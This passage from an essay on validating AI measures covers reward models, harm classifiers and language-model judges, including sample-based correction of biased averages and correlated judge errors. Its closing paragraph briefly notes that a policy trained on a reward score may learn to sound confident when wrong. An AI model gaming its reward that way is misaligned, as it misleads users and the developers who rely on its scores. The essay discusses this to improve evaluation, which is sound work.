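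If the score rises when engineers correct a wrong form in an answer and stays the same when they add filler, the reward model can detect that kind of error, though it may still miss a wrong deadline. If the score doesn't change after the correction, the developers shouldn't use it to judge that kind of accuracy, however well it correlates with expert ratings overall. Someone should also check the edited answers for unintended changes.

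Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check that uses coaching. If coaching improves students' schoolwork as well as their test scores, the test may well measure intellectual ability. If it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure of that ability. Training a policy on a reward model is a form of coaching, so comparing the reward model's scores with the quality of the policy's outputs also tests the reward model's validity.

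Li and colleagues suggest adjusting each score by having a language model rewrite the text to remove the construct while keeping the topic and style. The adjusted score is the original's score minus the rewrite's. If an answer scores 2.0 and a rewrite of the same length with the useful advice removed scores 1.6, the adjusted score is 0.4. This assumes that the rewriting model can identify which parts of the answer are useful. Li and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the method in case studies.

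### Other populations and later outcomes

A score should stay about the same after small changes to the procedure that are unrelated to the construct. Li and colleagues built eight versions of the gratitude measure, using different language models and ways of processing the text. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all versions give identical scores, was 0.85. Large differences between versions would have meant the results depended on arbitrary choices. But consistent scores can still measure the wrong thing, as medical costs did.

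A harder test is whether the same score means the same thing for different groups. Researchers have used satellite images to estimate poverty in places that survey teams can't reach, but Dell and Rambachan warn that the predictions often become less accurate when researchers apply a model trained in one region to another. For a reward model, developers could compare expert-rated helpfulness at equal scores across languages and subjects, much as researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with equal scores. If answers that score 2.0 are much less helpful in Spanish than in English, a cut-off of 2.0 will set a lower standard for Spanish. A difference in average scores alone wouldn't show a fault, because the assistant may give better answers in one language.

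Later outcomes can give evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. The company could check whether users who asked about the tax extension obtained it. A score that predicted this would have some practical value. If it also predicted fewer repeat questions and fewer failed attempts at other tasks, there would be stronger evidence that it measures helpfulness. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychopathic deviate scale, developed with psychiatric patients, on which hunters who had carelessly shot someone and professional actors also scored high. No single criterion covers these groups, but psychologists who knew the scale would have expected both results.

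A score may fail to predict an outcome even if it measures the construct. For example, a user may receive excellent advice and still miss the deadline. Successful prediction may also be misleading, because experienced users may both ask clearer questions and do better with the forms. Li and colleagues therefore suggest also testing an outcome that the construct can't affect. If the score predicts whether users filed on time last year, before they asked their question, it probably reflects differences between the users.

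In *AI Contextual Measurement for Recovering Individual and Group-Level Effects*, Jiang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested AI-generated measures by how well they reproduced relationships found with survey answers. Using the 2022 China Family Panel Studies, which asked people about their jobs, they had an AI system infer each person's working hours, computer use, foreign-language use and management duties from other information about them. They then compared how the inferred and reported measures related to job satisfaction, both between occupations and among people in the same occupation.

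The method worked best for working hours. Longer hours went with much lower satisfaction, both between and within occupations, whether the hours were reported or inferred. The method performed worse when it had only people's occupations and basic demographics, or when it had to infer several related characteristics at once. Jiang and colleagues say that it can't create information absent from the data and doesn't replace asking people directly. They also used it to measure job autonomy, for which the survey had no comparable question, but they don't present those results as proof that the measure is valid.

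### Correcting an average with a random sample

If developers need only an average, they may be able to correct a biased classifier's estimate without improving the classifier. Suppose a platform wants to know what share of a million comments is harmful, and its classifier flags 30% of them. Experts apply a written rubric to a random sample of 500 comments and flag 22%, while the classifier flags 30% of the same sample. The classifier therefore overstates the share by 8 percentage points, and subtracting that from its 30% for the whole million gives a corrected estimate of 22%.

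The general formula is

estimate = classifier's rate on all items + (experts' rate on sample − classifier's rate on sample)

The estimate equals the experts' rate here because the classifier flagged the same share of the sample as of the whole. If it had flagged 33% of the sample, the sample would probably have contained a higher share of harmful comments than the whole, and the estimate would have been 30 + (22 − 33) = 19%.

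Dell and Rambachan explain that the correction works no matter how biased the classifier is, because random sampling lets researchers estimate the classifier's average error without knowing why it errs. A more accurate classifier makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that in the sample 10% of comments are flagged only by the classifier and 2% only by the experts. The 95% interval is about 3.0 percentage points either side of 22%, compared with 3.6 for the experts' labels alone. Without the classifier, the experts would need to label about 755 comments to get the same precision. Dell and Rambachan say that when a classifier is reasonably accurate, a couple of hundred high-quality labels are often enough for a yes/no measure.

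The sample has to represent all the items. If experts looked only at comments containing certain keywords, the platform wouldn't learn how often the classifier was wrong about the rest. When harmful comments are rare, researchers can sample suspicious ones more often, as long as every comment has a known chance of selection and they weight the results accordingly.

The correction doesn't repair individual predictions. In the example, the experts consider a third of the flagged comments harmless, but the platform can't identify those comments from the corrected average. The correction also wouldn't help a reward model choose between two answers. It doesn't correct averages for separate groups either, because each group would need enough expert labels of its own.

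The corrected 22% is the share of comments that are harmful by the experts' definition. If the rubric counts every detailed discussion of self-harm as harmful, the corrected figure will include advice from doctors. If annotators misread the rubric, the estimate will reflect their mistakes. Dell and Rambachan therefore recommend a small, closely supervised sample over a large one of doubtful quality.

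### Language models as judges

Developers who use a language model as a judge have to choose the model and write its instructions. Dell and Rambachan show how much such choices can matter when researchers use language models to label text. They cite Baumann and colleagues (2025), who repeated labeling tasks from 21 published studies and could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant by rewording the prompt a few times. A developer who tries several judges and reports the one that favors the new product has the same problem. Judges can be unstable even with a fixed prompt, as Wu found when he urged them to reconsider their choices.

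Agreement among several judges is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because judges, like human labelers, can make the same mistakes. Dell and Rambachan expect errors to be correlated because leading models have similar designs and training data. They cite evidence that models tend to fail on the same test questions, and that more capable models make more similar errors. Researchers can calculate how strongly the errors would have to be correlated to overturn a conclusion, then compare that with the correlation on questions with known answers.

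The correction with a random sample also works for judges. Suppose a judge prefers a new assistant to the old one in 58% of 10,000 comparisons. Experts review a random 400 of these and prefer the new assistant in 51%, compared with the judge's 57%. The corrected rate is 58 + (51 − 57) = 52%. If the judge and the experts disagree on 26% of the sample, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 57%, so the developer can't yet conclude that experts would prefer the new assistant. The judge's 10,000 verdicts alone would have given a misleadingly narrow interval around 58%.

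### Can validation ever end?

Cronbach and Meehl give up the search for a final standard against which to validate a measure. That search could go on without end. The company could check its classifier against experts, the experts against users' later success, and that success against some better standard. Cronbach and Meehl quote a description of this as "infinite frustration". Without a final standard, several imperfect measures can still support one another, and researchers can estimate how far a score reflects the construct without declaring it valid or invalid.

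They illustrate this with a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% (0.40²) of its reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound for creativity's share is 36% (0.60²), so the share seems to lie between 36% and 84%. More studies could narrow that range, but it already rules out both a worthless test and a perfect one. The same calculation wouldn't work for helpfulness and length, because helpful answers may need to be longer.

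Evidence that a model measures the construct is harder to collect when the failures that matter are rare. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 200 answers has an 82% chance of containing no dangerous ones. Developers would need a much larger sample or a deliberate search for dangerous answers. Some outcomes also take months to observe. A reward model that passed its tests may need new ones when the policy or its users change.

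But many researchers stop long before reaching these limits. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed ways to measure social concepts from text.

| Evidence reported | Full | Partial | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability or stability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement with an independent measure | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Separation from unwanted traits | 0 | 11 | 6 |
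| Prediction of outside outcomes | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The sample is small, and the ratings reflect only what the papers reported and depend on how strictly Li and colleagues defined full evidence. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* describes a similar problem in psychology, where few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

A developer can decide how much to test by asking whether the remaining explanations for a score would change how they use it. Suppose a score might partly reflect a confident tone. If the developer uses it only to choose which answers an adviser checks first, a mistake wastes some of the adviser's time. If the developer trains a policy on the score, the policy may learn to sound confident when it's wrong, so it would be worth first changing only the tone of a few hundred answers to see whether a more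 confident tone raises the score.
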